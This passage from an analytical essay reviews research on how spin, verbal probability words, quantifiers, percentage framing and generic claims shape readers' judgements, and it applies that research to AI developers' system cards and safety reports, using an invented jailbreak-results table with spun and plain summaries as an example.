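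Shinohara and colleagues infer that well-read clinicians can recognise an overstated conclusion when they can also read the main results. That may be right, but some of the original conclusions in their study were not very overstated. In one, on exercise for menopausal symptoms, the trialists reported "strong evidence" that the exercise did not relieve hot flushes, and added that it might slightly improve sleep and mood. The sentence that replaced this conclusion is, if anything, less negative about the main result. In another, on depression, the trialists admitted that the treatment did not improve symptoms.

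If these two abstracts could not mislead anyone and the other three had the full SPIIN effect of 0.71 points, the average effect over all five would be about 0.43, which is still above the upper limit of 0.28. Weak overstatement alone therefore doesn't account for the difference between the experiments, unless the true SPIIN effect is well below 0.71, as its interval allows.

### Why the two experiments disagree

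Chance could explain much of the disagreement. The two estimates are 0.78 points apart, and the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.05 to 1.5. The interval barely excludes zero, and the gap is also borderline when measured in standard deviations.

The difference in readers is a poor explanation for the different results. Experienced trial researchers ought to resist spin better than family doctors, yet spin affected the researchers and not the doctors. The Japanese doctors who took part were probably keener readers of research than their colleagues, since only about 11% of those invited opened the survey site and nearly two-thirds of the participants had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine. But they are unlikely to have been keener than people who run cancer trials.

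The extent of the rewriting is a more promising explanation. A SPIIN reader might not have been able to learn the primary result from the spun abstract, whereas every doctor in the Japanese study could find it. If this explanation is right, a favourable conclusion does little harm when the main result appears nearby, and the harm comes from leaving that result out. That would help people who write rules for safety reports, because requiring a number is easier than regulating tone.

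The Naranex experiment is the best test of that idea, and it suggests that printing the number isn't enough. Jankowski and colleagues gave 297 people, four-fifths of them health students, one of four versions of their abstract. All four gave the same estimate, a 1.31-point difference in Naranex's favour on a 24-point disability scale. The result was just short of significance (p = .06) in two versions and just significant (p = .04) in the other two. One version in each pair had spin in the title, results and conclusion. Readers then rated how far they agreed that Naranex was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

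| Median agreement that Naranex is better | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsignificant result (p = .06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant result (p = .04) | 7 | 7 |

Readers of both nonsignificant versions saw the estimate, its interval and the p-value, yet spin moved the median from one end of the scale almost to the other. One reason may be that only the plain version contained the words "no statistically significant difference". In Shinohara and colleagues' sample abstract, both versions contain a sentence of that kind. Such a sentence may protect readers more than the figures do. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the spun Naranex abstract also had favourable subgroup results that the plain one lacked.

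The left-hand column of the table also shows a problem with the plain abstract. Its readers went from flat disagreement at p = .06 to full agreement at p = .04, although the evidence is nearly identical. A median of 1 is hard to defend when the best estimate favours Naranex. While the spun abstract made readers too confident that the drug was better, the plain one probably made many too confident that it wasn't. Someone who rewrites a safety summary could make the same mistake by changing "we could not show an improvement" to "there was no improvement".

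The wording of the rating questions also matters. A treatment that only equals the standard one can still be beneficial to patients, so a middling rating after a null result in the first two experiments isn't necessarily an error. Asking whether readers agree that Naranex is *better* tests the comparison directly, although they can answer by repeating the conclusion.

### Other readers and other texts

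Later trials of the same kind have mostly found larger effects than SPIIN did. Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial*, gave 128 physiotherapists in India one abstract, either with a high level of spin or without spin. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, showed 900 patients and carers news stories about drugs, rather than abstracts, across three trials. The table gives the effect of spin on readers' ratings of the treatment's benefit, on a scale from 0 to 10. The standardised differences for physiotherapists and for patients and carers are calculated from the published averages.

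| Experiment | Readers | Effect of spin | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIIN | Cancer researchers | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) | 0.24 |
| Shinohara and colleagues | Primary care doctors | −0.07 (−0.42 to 0.28) | −0.03 |
| Khanpara and Prakash | Physiotherapists | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) | 0.7 |
| Boutron, Haneef and colleagues | Patients and carers | 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The studies differed in their texts as well as their readers, so they don't establish that expertise shrinks the effect. The physiotherapists all read the same abstract, and their result may reflect that abstract more than their profession. For the news stories, the researchers added cautions to the versions without spin, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. This new and highly relevant information should have made readers more doubtful. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues suggest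 that trial researchers were less affected partly because abstracts contain less spin and more data than news stories.

Some readers will also ask a language model to summarise a technical document, which may not remove the spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that language models were more susceptible to spin in oncology abstracts than clinicians and medical researchers were. It also found that the models carried spin over into plain-language versions, although they could detect it accurately when prompted to. A customer who asks a chatbot to summarise a system card could therefore receive the developer's emphasis without seeing the original wording.

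### One table of results, two safety summaries

The method carries over quite easily to AI safety reports. An old precedent, *Analyzing the same data in two ways*, presents an invented chemotherapy trial as two articles with opposite conclusions. Those articles differ in their statistical methods as well as their prose, whereas the invented example below varies only the prose. In it, a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, having declared in advance that the main test is the share of jailbreak attempts that produce harmful answers.

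| Requests | Harmful answers, old model | Harmful answers, new model | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jailbreaks (main test) | 40 of 1,000 | 34 of 1,000 | −0.6 (−2.3 to 1.1) |
| Jailbreaks in English | 24 of 600 | 12 of 600 | −2.0 (−3.9 to −0.1) |
| Jailbreaks in other languages | 16 of 400 | 22 of 400 | +1.5 (−1.4 to 4.4) |
| Direct harmful requests | 20 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.2) |

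A summary with spin might read:

> The new model is substantially safer than its predecessor. Harmful answers to direct requests fell by 60%, from 20 to 8 in 1,000. Harmful answers to English jailbreaks halved, from 24 to 12 in 600, and those to all jailbreaks also fell, from 40 to 34 in 1,000. These results support a wider release.

The same summary without spin:

> Our main test did not establish that the new model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor. Harmful answers went from 40 to 34 in 1,000, a change that chance could easily produce. For English jailbreaks alone, they went from 24 to 12 in 600. Harmful answers to direct requests fell from 20 to 8 in 1,000.

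Both summaries give the same counts, and their lengths differ by fewer than 25 words. Neither gives the figures for other languages, where the new model did slightly worse, but a careful reader who knows that the 1,000 jailbreaks include the 600 English ones can find them by subtraction. The spun version doesn't show which test was the main one or how uncertain its result is. An experimenter could strengthen the manipulation, as in SPIIN, by deleting the clause about all jailbreaks from the spun summary. To follow Shinohara and colleagues instead, the experimenter would keep the middle of the summary fixed and change only the closing judgement.

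The experimenter could ask readers how many harmful answers they expect from the new model in another 1,000 such jailbreaks, instead of asking for a rating of benefit. The best answer is about 34 under either version.

Spin is harder to identify in system cards than in clinical trial abstracts. Researchers can call a trial abstract spun because the investigators named a primary outcome beforehand. System cards contain many evaluations and have no established equivalent of a primary outcome, so a developer that opens with its best result hasn't visibly departed from a plan. Anthropic's September cards put the low over-refusal rate before the results on harmful requests, but that order may reflect nothing more than habit. Outsiders could judge such choices much more easily if developers named their main tests before running them.

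## Words for likelihood: "unlikely", "low", "very low"

A developer can also sum up its evidence in a word such as "unlikely" or "low" and give no number. Psychologists call these terms verbal probabilities. Readers have to supply their own numbers, which differ widely. Most of the evidence for this comes from climate science and intelligence analysis, where institutions have tried to standardize what these words mean.

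### How researchers measure what a word means

The simplest method is to ask people for the number a word brings to mind. In an earlier survey reported in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022), the median answers were 20% for "unlikely", 10% for "improbable", 5% for "highly unlikely" and 2% for "almost no chance". The spread around each median was at least 15 percentage points, so many people had a much higher number in mind. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to interpret a word consistently, but people differ widely from one another. Two members of a release committee could therefore agree that a harm is "unlikely" and disagree about its probability without noticing.

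Few people think that "unlikely" means exactly 20%, so researchers often ask for the lowest and highest acceptable values as well. From these answers they can draw a membership function, which shows how well each probability fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, used a triangular version. If a reader's lowest value is a, best value b and highest value c, the fit of a probability x is

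(x − a)/(b − a) for x between a and b, and (c − x)/(c − b) for x between b and c

and it is zero everywhere else. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 10% to 40%, with 20% as the best value. Then 15% and 30% both fit the word at 0.5, and 5% doesn't fit it at all. If the same reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 20%, with 8% as the best value, the two triangles cross at about 14.5%. Below that point "very unlikely" is the better description. Wintle and colleagues averaged such functions over hundreds of people to find where one word gives way to the next.

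### Two fixed scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave its report writers seven phrases for likelihood, each with a range of probabilities. The US intelligence agencies have a similar scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203.

| IPCC phrase | Probability | ICD 203 phrase | Probability |
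|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a probability of 15% is "unlikely" in an IPCC climate report and "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report. NATO uses a different scale, on which "likely" starts at 60%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 5% event also counts as "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues point out that few readers would guess this.

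### Readers of climate reports

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's phrases as its authors intend. They recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71 from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

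Having the table helped only a little. Across all the phrases, 19% of people's ranges lay wholly inside the IPCC's range when they had the table, compared with 13% when they didn't. For "very unlikely", the table made no visible difference, and about half of the readers in each group gave a range entirely above 10%.

Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better. The table shows the median best estimates from the 132 people who read words alone, with or without access to the IPCC's table, and from the 91 who read words with numbers.

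| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Words alone | Words with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Among people who read words alone, the median was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If readers of system cards are similar, they may see little difference between "low" and "very low".

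The wording of the sentences may explain part of this result. Budescu and colleagues had reworded some of them to balance the set, and three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. One, for example, said that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. The researchers averaged each person's answers to the three sentences for each phrase, so someone who missed the "not" and answered 90% once and 5% twice would average 33%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, which counts against this explanation. The sentences with "very likely" had no double negatives, and a quarter of the volunteers still put that phrase below 70%.

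Readers' estimates were nearly always too close to the middle of the scale. Some of this is inevitable, because a careless answer about a 5% event has much more room to be too high than too low. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports the same pattern in later work by Budescu's group. This suggests that "very unlikely" on its own in a safety report would alarm many readers more than the writer intended.

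The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41% when the sentence included the numbers. The comparison was not fully randomised, since the first 79 volunteers could only join the groups without numbers. A later survey by Budescu's group, which Wintle and colleagues describe, found a similar gain. Readers' estimates agreed with the guidelines 40% of the time when the range was given in brackets and 27% when there was only a link to a table. Readers clicked that link about one time in eight. A glossary at the back of a system card would probably do little good, because few readers would look at it.

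Volunteers also responded to the width of the printed range. For "very unlikely", those who saw the narrow range gave their own range about 12 points wide, compared with 20 points for those who saw the IPCC's. A writer with strong evidence can therefore convey its strength by printing a narrower range, but not by using the word alone.

### Readers of intelligence reports

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American scale, ICD 203. They showed 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports. Some people could click through to the scale's table, some could hover over the likelihood phrase to see its numerical range, some saw the range in brackets in the text, and some saw no numbers. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought the authors meant.

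The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, divided by the total span of the two ranges. If someone answers 1% to 15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5% to 20%, the overlap is 10 points and the total span is 19, which gives 53%. The average was 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets and 32% when there were no numbers. Neither the table nor the hover text helped much.

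The measure penalises people for giving a narrower range than the official one, which may partly explain why the score was only 66% when the answer was printed in the sentence. Someone who answered 10% to 15% would be inside the official range but would score only 33%. A more serious limit is that participants reported what they thought the authors meant. They could copy the printed range accurately and still believe the true risk was higher or lower.

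People interpreted "unlikely" least consistently, followed by "very unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". This is unfortunate for safety reports, which mostly need words for low likelihoods.

An institution can choose a scale that fits how people already use the words, instead of teaching readers a new one. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues used membership functions and best estimates from a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts to set the boundaries between phrases, then checked the results with a small group of British analysts. Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 809 members of the public. The choice of sample matters because analysts mostly write these reports, while officials and sometimes the public read them. A scale for system cards would need to fit how the developer's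 staff use the words, and also how the legislators and customers who rely on the cards understand them.

Some practitioners doubt that a fixed scale is worth using. A writer with experience of the work argues in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that analysts seldom consult ICD 203, and that a customer who knows an event is "likely" often knows enough. The word can be enough when any probability above a half would lead to the same decision. It is much less adequate for a catastrophe, because 5% and 0.05% would both be "unlikely" in ordinary speech but should lead to very different decisions.

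### Words that point towards or away from the event

Two phrases can express the same probability and still leave different impressions. "There is a small chance that the model will help an attacker" draws attention to the possibility that it will, while "It is unlikely that the model will do so" draws attention to the possibility that it won't. The psychologists Teigen and Brun call this property directionality. Researchers can detect it by asking people to continue the sentence after "because". People tend to give reasons why the event might happen after "a small chance" and reasons why it might not after "unlikely".

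Directionality can change the advice people give as well as their impressions. In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun asked people whether a friend with migraine should try a new treatment. People recommended it much more often when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", although people translate the two phrases into similar probabilities. Asking readers only for a number would have missed this effect.

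The readers may have had good reasons, since a doctor who says "some possibility" probably thinks the treatment worth considering, and a friend can reasonably take that as a hint. This information leakage is stronger than with 980 refusals and 20 harmful answers, because vague words leave more for the reader to infer. An experimenter could reduce it, but not eliminate it, by printing the same probability beside both phrases.

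Ratings of risk can also draw attention towards harm or away from it. "The risk is very low" draws attention away from harm, while "there is a risk, though a very small one" draws attention to it. "Few harmful answers" and "a few harmful answers" differ in the same way. Anthropic's February rating for Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible", does both.

### Stating uncertainty and keeping trust

A developer may avoid numbers because it fears that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust it less. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes how van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five British surveys with 5,780 participants. Participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a sentence warning that it was uncertain.

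The range slightly reduced trust in the figure but did not significantly change trust in its source. The verbal warning reduced trust in the figure more and slightly reduced trust in the source. In the fifth survey, a field experiment with readers of BBC News, the effects were smaller and none of the changes in trust was significant.

The verbal warning may have led people to overestimate the uncertainty, as AI Impacts suggests, but it also contained less information than the range. A reader who learns only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether that means by 1% or 50%, and may sensibly trust it less. The verbal version also used no probability words, so the surveys don't compare "unlikely" with "10%". They suggest that a developer with a harmful-response rate of 2% risks little by printing the interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, and that a vague caution would be worse.

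### When a language model passes the words on

A chatbot that summarises a safety report may also turn numbers into words or words into numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked each of 19 language models ten times what probability it attaches to each of 11 words and phrases. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of human readers.

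On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Petridis and colleagues also report totals for pairs of opposites, which give the average gap for other words. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 95.7, so the models' answers averaged about 5 points higher per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", they averaged only about 1.4 points higher.

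Petridis and colleagues single out negative words such as "unlikely" as the biased ones in their abstract, but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. The extra gap for negative words averaged 2.1 points and was borderline significant, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The upward shift for words in general is much better supported.

When the model converts "unlikely" in a system card into a number, the number will tend to be higher than most people would have assumed. Readers will also tend to assume too low a number if the model starts with a number and replaces it with "unlikely".

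Petridis and colleagues also tested the models' consistency. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number that word represents. GPT-5.5's two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points. Llama3-8B, a small open model, was off by almost 28 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 it would have made by always answering 50. An error of 4.5 points is minor for a weather forecast, but it is 45 times as large as a risk of 0.1%. Errors may be smaller near the ends of the scale, but the models answered in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the test couldn't show how they handle risks far below 1%.

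Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, gives a less favourable account of a separate study. He and his colleagues found that models agree with people on extreme words such as "impossible" but differ sharply on hedges such as "maybe". The models' estimates also shifted between English and Chinese prompts. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since both studies found agreement at the extremes and disagreement in the middle. Petridis and colleagues gave the models isolated words instead of documents to summarise, so it is still unclear how often summaries distort a risk rating. A developer can make distortion less likely by including a number that the summary can copy.

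### What "very low" leaves open

Anthropic's alignment risk ratings of "very low" and "low" have no numbers attached. The experiments tested "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and people may interpret "low" differently, but the fixed scales show how wide a range such phrases can cover. If "very low" meant the same as the IPCC's "very unlikely", it would cover anything under 10%. On the American scale, the lowest phrase covers 1% to 5%. Most people would consider a 4% chance of catastrophe alarmingly high, so neither scale distinguishes finely enough among low probabilities. A useful scale for such harms would have to include probabilities of one in 1,000 and lower, like the finer of the two answer forms that Slovic and Monahan gave to clinicians.

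"Very low risk" is also more ambiguous than "very unlikely", because risk combines likelihood with severity. Suppose a developer calls a risk "very low" whenever the probability of the event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause is below one. An accident that would kill 10 people then qualifies at any probability under 10%, while a disaster that would kill 10,000 qualifies only under 0.01%. Readers who assume that "very low" describes only the likelihood will reach different conclusions from readers who assume that it already allows for severity. Naming the harm, as Anthropic's September cards do with "catastrophic", only partly removes this ambiguity.

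Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret vague likelihood phrases differently depending on how serious the consequences are, for example whether the phrase describes infection or death. According to Budescu and colleagues, readers may also disagree about what event the writer means. Their study used a sentence in which a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation was described as very unlikely, and readers could differ on what counts as large. "Catastrophic harm from misalignment" has the same problem, and a rating of its likelihood also needs a time period, because a risk of 0.1% a month is about 1.2% a year.

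A likelihood rating can also reflect the assessor's confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "low confidence" and "low likelihood" are easy to confuse. A single rating can make the two even harder to separate. Anthropic said it changed its rating from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty, but readers can't tell from the label whether it also thinks harm has become more likely.

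The two are connected, so the change may be perfectly coherent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model is well aligned, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and otherwise puts it at 5%. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.6%

If disappointing news about other models reduces the assessor's confidence to 70%, the overall probability rises to about 1.6%, although nobody has learned anything new about this model. A reader would want to know both the new figure and the reason for it. With an invented figure, a developer could write:

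> We think it very unlikely (below 0.1%) that this model will cause more than 50 deaths in the next 12 months. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because our tests cover only the kinds of misuse we thought of.

This wording separates likelihood, severity and confidence and makes the number easy to see, but it can't make the number well founded. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both frequentist methods, which treat probability as how often something would happen in repeated trials, and Bayesian methods, which treat it as a degree of belief that evidence can change. He concludes that the IPCC's language fits neither interpretation properly. Safety reports have the same mixture. An upper limit on the failure rate based on 300 clean test runs is frequentist, while a probability of 0.1% for a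 catastrophe that has never happened can only be a degree of belief. Readers therefore need to know how a number was produced, especially when it looks precise.

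## Words for quantity and claims with no quantity

A developer could describe 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests as "few", "a few" or "only a few", and the 980 refusals as "nearly all". The developer could also leave the quantity out and write that the model refuses harmful requests. Psychologists have studied both kinds of wording, mostly in sentences about meetings, food and medicine.

### "Few" and "a few"

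Linguists call words such as "few" and "many" quantifiers. The psychologists Linda Moxey and Tony Sanford argued that these words affect both the amount readers imagine and what they think about next. *The time course of processing of natural language quantification* (Paterson, 1996) describes how they tested this in 1987. People read a sentence such as "Few of the MPs attended the meeting", followed by the word "They", and completed the second sentence. "They" could mean the MPs who came or those who stayed away, and the researchers classified each answer by which group "They" referred to.

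| What people wrote about | After "few" | After "a few" | After "only a few" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs who stayed away | 62.5% | 0% | 5% |
| MPs who came | 35% | 95% | 95% |
| Something else | 2.5% | 5% | 0% |

In a second study, 61% of the answers after "few" and 79% of those after "not many" were about the absent MPs. After "a few", people usually wrote about what the MPs did next, while after "few" they tended to explain why the others had stayed away.

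The effect also appears when people only read. Paterson timed people reading pairs of sentences. The first sentence said that either "a few" or "few" of the MPs attended a meeting, and the second said that either "their presence" or "their absence" helped the meeting run smoothly. After "a few", people read the sentence about presence more easily. After "few", they could make sense of either sentence but found the one about absence somewhat easier.

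If safety reports work the same way, a committee member who reads "few requests got a harmful answer" will think about the requests the model handled well, and perhaps about why its safeguards worked. A member who reads "a few requests got a harmful answer" will think about the failures. That member may ask what they were, and is more likely to ask how severe they were, which a count doesn't show. But these experiments measured what people wrote and how fast they read, so they don't show that either reader would judge the risk higher.

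"Few" and "a few" aren't equivalent frames, even when both describe the same 20 answers. If few requests got a harmful answer, then few got a detailed harmful answer, even if none did. "Few" therefore sets an upper limit and is strictly compatible with zero, whereas "a few" means there were some. A reader who knows only the wording has a small but valid reason to worry more about "a few".

"Few" may also hint at what the writer expected. Sanford, Dawydiak and Moxey (2007), in *A Unified Account of Quantifer Perspective Effects in Discourse*, propose that a negative quantifier asserts one amount and brings to mind a larger one. "Not all of the boys went to the party", for example, suggests that all of them might have gone. In their experiments, a linguistic test of whether a quantifier expresses denial almost perfectly predicted which group people would write about. On this account, "few requests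 got a harmful answer" suggests that more harmful answers were to be expected, which makes the model look better without giving a figure.

Readers' expectations also affect how they respond to a word like "few". Moxey and Sanford asked people to continue either "Few of the children hated Santa Claus" or "Few of the children liked Santa Claus". In both cases, most continuations were about the children who didn't (90% and 75%). But only 30% of people explained why so few children hated him, while 80% explained why so few liked him. A reader who already assumes that chatbots are safe may likewise see nothing to explain in "few harmful answers".

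### "Only", "nearly all" and "many"

"Only" marks an amount as smaller than expected. "Only 20 of 1,000 requests got a harmful answer" gives the same count as the sentence without "only", but adds the writer's opinion that 20 is low. The effect of "only" depends on the context. In a later experiment, hardly any of the people who continued a text after "Only a few of the MPs were at the meeting" wrote about the absent MPs. But when the text said that only a few children ate their ice cream, which is more surprising, two-thirds of the continuations were about the children who didn't.

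"Almost" works in the opposite direction. Paterson illustrates work by Jarvella and Lundquist (1994) with an election example, in which readers expect John Smith to win if he got "almost 500 votes" and to lose if he got "only 500 votes". A developer could use the same contrast by writing that a model refused "almost 98%" or "only 98%" of harmful requests.

Jarvella and Lundquist tested the idea with a story about a beauty contest between two favourites. One of them received high marks from "almost all" or "only a few" of the judges, and the next sentence described an unnamed woman as ahead or behind. When the two descriptions matched, such as "almost all" with "ahead", agreement that the woman was the contestant just mentioned was 95%. When they clashed, agreement that she was the rival was 80%. The experiment shows that readers draw conclusions from these phrases. It doesn't show that the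 same amount looks different in different words, because "almost all" and "only a few" describe very different amounts. "Nearly all" presumably works like "almost all", but it could describe a refusal rate of 95% or 99.9%, and the first leaves 50 times as many requests unrefused as the second.

Adding "very" does little to make the amount clearer. Moxey and Sanford found that people gave similar numbers for "few" and "very few", and in a study by Budescu and colleagues, volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

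The number people understand by "many" depends on what they expect. They took "many people" to mean a larger number outside a fish and chip shop than outside a fire station, because they expect a bigger crowd at the shop. *Moral asymmetries and the semantics of many* (Egré and Cova) found in four experiments that people also require less to call something "many" when it is bad. Readers might therefore accept "many" for 20 harmful answers in 1,000 but not for 20 spelling mistakes. Words for quantity are also unclear when the total is large, since 20,000 harmful answers in a million are "few" as a share but hardly so as a count.

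### What a percentage brings to mind

Sanford, Moxey and colleagues extended the idea to numbers in *Perspective in Statements of Quantity, with Implications for Consumer Psychology* (2002). They described food products by either the percentage of fat or the percentage that was fat-free. When people read the fat percentage, they judged products with more fat to be less healthy. When they read the fat-free percentage, the amount of fat affected their judgements less in one experiment and not at all in another. The researchers suggest that the fat-free description stops people from using what they know about healthy levels of fat.

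Reporting refusal rates instead of rates of harmful answers could make AI models look safer and hide differences between them. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests and another to 10%, and both refuse all other requests. Readers who see those figures might consider the second model much riskier, while readers who see refusal rates of 98% and 90% might consider both models good. This may not happen if readers don't know what rate of harmful answers is normal. It could matter more for a committee that has set a 1% limit on harmful answers, since it would have to convert the refusal rates before applying the limit.

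The food results also have a less worrying explanation. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the possibility that "75% lean" suggests that minced beef is typically less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. Readers who take this into account are reasonably using information conveyed by the choice of wording, which is called information leakage. "2% harmful" could likewise suggest that most models have a lower rate of harmful output.

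The size of the percentage may also matter. *Characteristics of quantifiers moderate the framing effect* (Holford, Juanchich and Sirota) reports that some studies found a larger framing effect between "75% lean" and "25% fat" than between "95% lean" and "5% fat", while others found no difference. If the studies that found a difference are right, framing may have less effect on the failure rates in system cards, which are mostly below 5%.

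Holford and colleagues kept the amount fixed and changed the noun, which avoided comparing a large number with a small one. In their first experiment, 190 people rated the healthiness of a food that provided a certain share of their daily "energy" or "calories". People like the word "energy" better, and they rated the food as healthier when it was described that way at shares of 70% (d = 0.78) and 40% (d = 0.38). At 20%, the effect reversed (d = −0.41), presumably because a small amount of something bad sounds better than a small amount of something good.

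System cards nearly always describe small amounts of something bad. Anthropic's phrase "undesirable responses" is milder than "harmful answers", but if this pattern holds for system cards, a low rate of "harmful answers" might reassure readers more. This is a guess based on an experiment on food labels, and people reading about safety may find the harsher phrase alarming however low the rate is.

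Holford and colleagues also expected the framing effect to be larger with words ("low", "medium", "high") than with percentages, but they found no significant difference in any of their five experiments. They cite one study, by Welkenhuysen and colleagues (2001), in which only words had an effect. People were more likely to want a prenatal test after reading about a "moderate chance" of a baby with cystic fibrosis than about a "high chance" of a baby without it. The preference disappeared when the chances were given as 25% and 75%. Replacing a number with a word probably doesn't make framing much stronger, although it does make the amount less clear.

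### Generics

A generic is a general claim in the present tense with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" or "the model refuses harmful requests". It allows exceptions, so 20 harmful answers in 1,000 don't clearly make the second claim false. But readers may not expect many exceptions. In earlier work by Cimpian and colleagues, undergraduates took generics to apply to almost all members of a group.

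In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how laypeople and experts interpret such claims. They recruited 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Each person read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, six as generics, six in the past tense and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". The form of each conclusion varied at random. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

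Participants rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 on three questions. The first asked how widely the conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The others asked how credible the conclusion was and how much impact it would have, such as whether they would share or use it. The table compares the other two forms with generics, averaged over people and language models.

| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
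|---|---|---|
| Generality | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The wording clearly changed how general a finding seemed. Peters and colleagues had predicted that generics would also be the most credible, but past-tense claims scored 0.05 points higher. That difference is too small to matter much, though it suggests that writers lose little credibility by using the past tense.

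Peters and colleagues expected laypeople to give the highest ratings. Laypeople did rate the conclusions as more general and credible than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, but both language models gave higher ratings still. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were more than a point above laypeople's. Peters and colleagues also expected scientists to react less to wording than laypeople, but psychologists reacted more when they judged generality.

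#### Who generalises from the past tense

Peters and colleagues present the gaps between groups as differences in how they read generics, but the published figures are probably averages over all three wordings. They are almost identical to those from a simpler model that assumes the same gap for every wording. That would be an odd coincidence if they covered only generics, because the groups reacted very differently to the past tense. If they are averages, the published results also imply a separate gap for each wording. The table gives these estimates for generality, in points above or below laypeople.

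| Group | Average (published) | Generics | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.18 | +0.38 | +0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.43 | +0.71 | +0.45 |

On these estimates, psychologists and laypeople hardly disagreed about generics and disagreed most about the past tense. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' generality ratings by roughly three-quarters of a point, laypeople's by only about a quarter of a point, and the language models' hardly at all. Peters and colleagues likewise warn that the past tense may not stop laypeople from overgeneralising, citing a study of laypeople by Clelland and Haigh (2025) that found no difference in generality between the two forms.

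The ratings may partly reflect what people thought a sentence claimed rather than whether they believed it. Someone could recognise that "statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a claim about people in general and still doubt it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't separate the two. An experiment on safety reports could separate them by asking readers both what the developer is claiming and how the model would respond to untested requests.

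#### From "refuses" to "refused 980 of 1,000"

"The model refused 980 of the 1,000 requests we tried" gives a count, shows that there were exceptions and limits the claim to a particular set of requests. The generic claim "the model refuses harmful requests" does none of these. Readers can roughly infer the generic claim from the count, but not the reverse, so the two aren't equivalent frames. If readers judged the model safer after reading the generic claim, the missing information could explain it.

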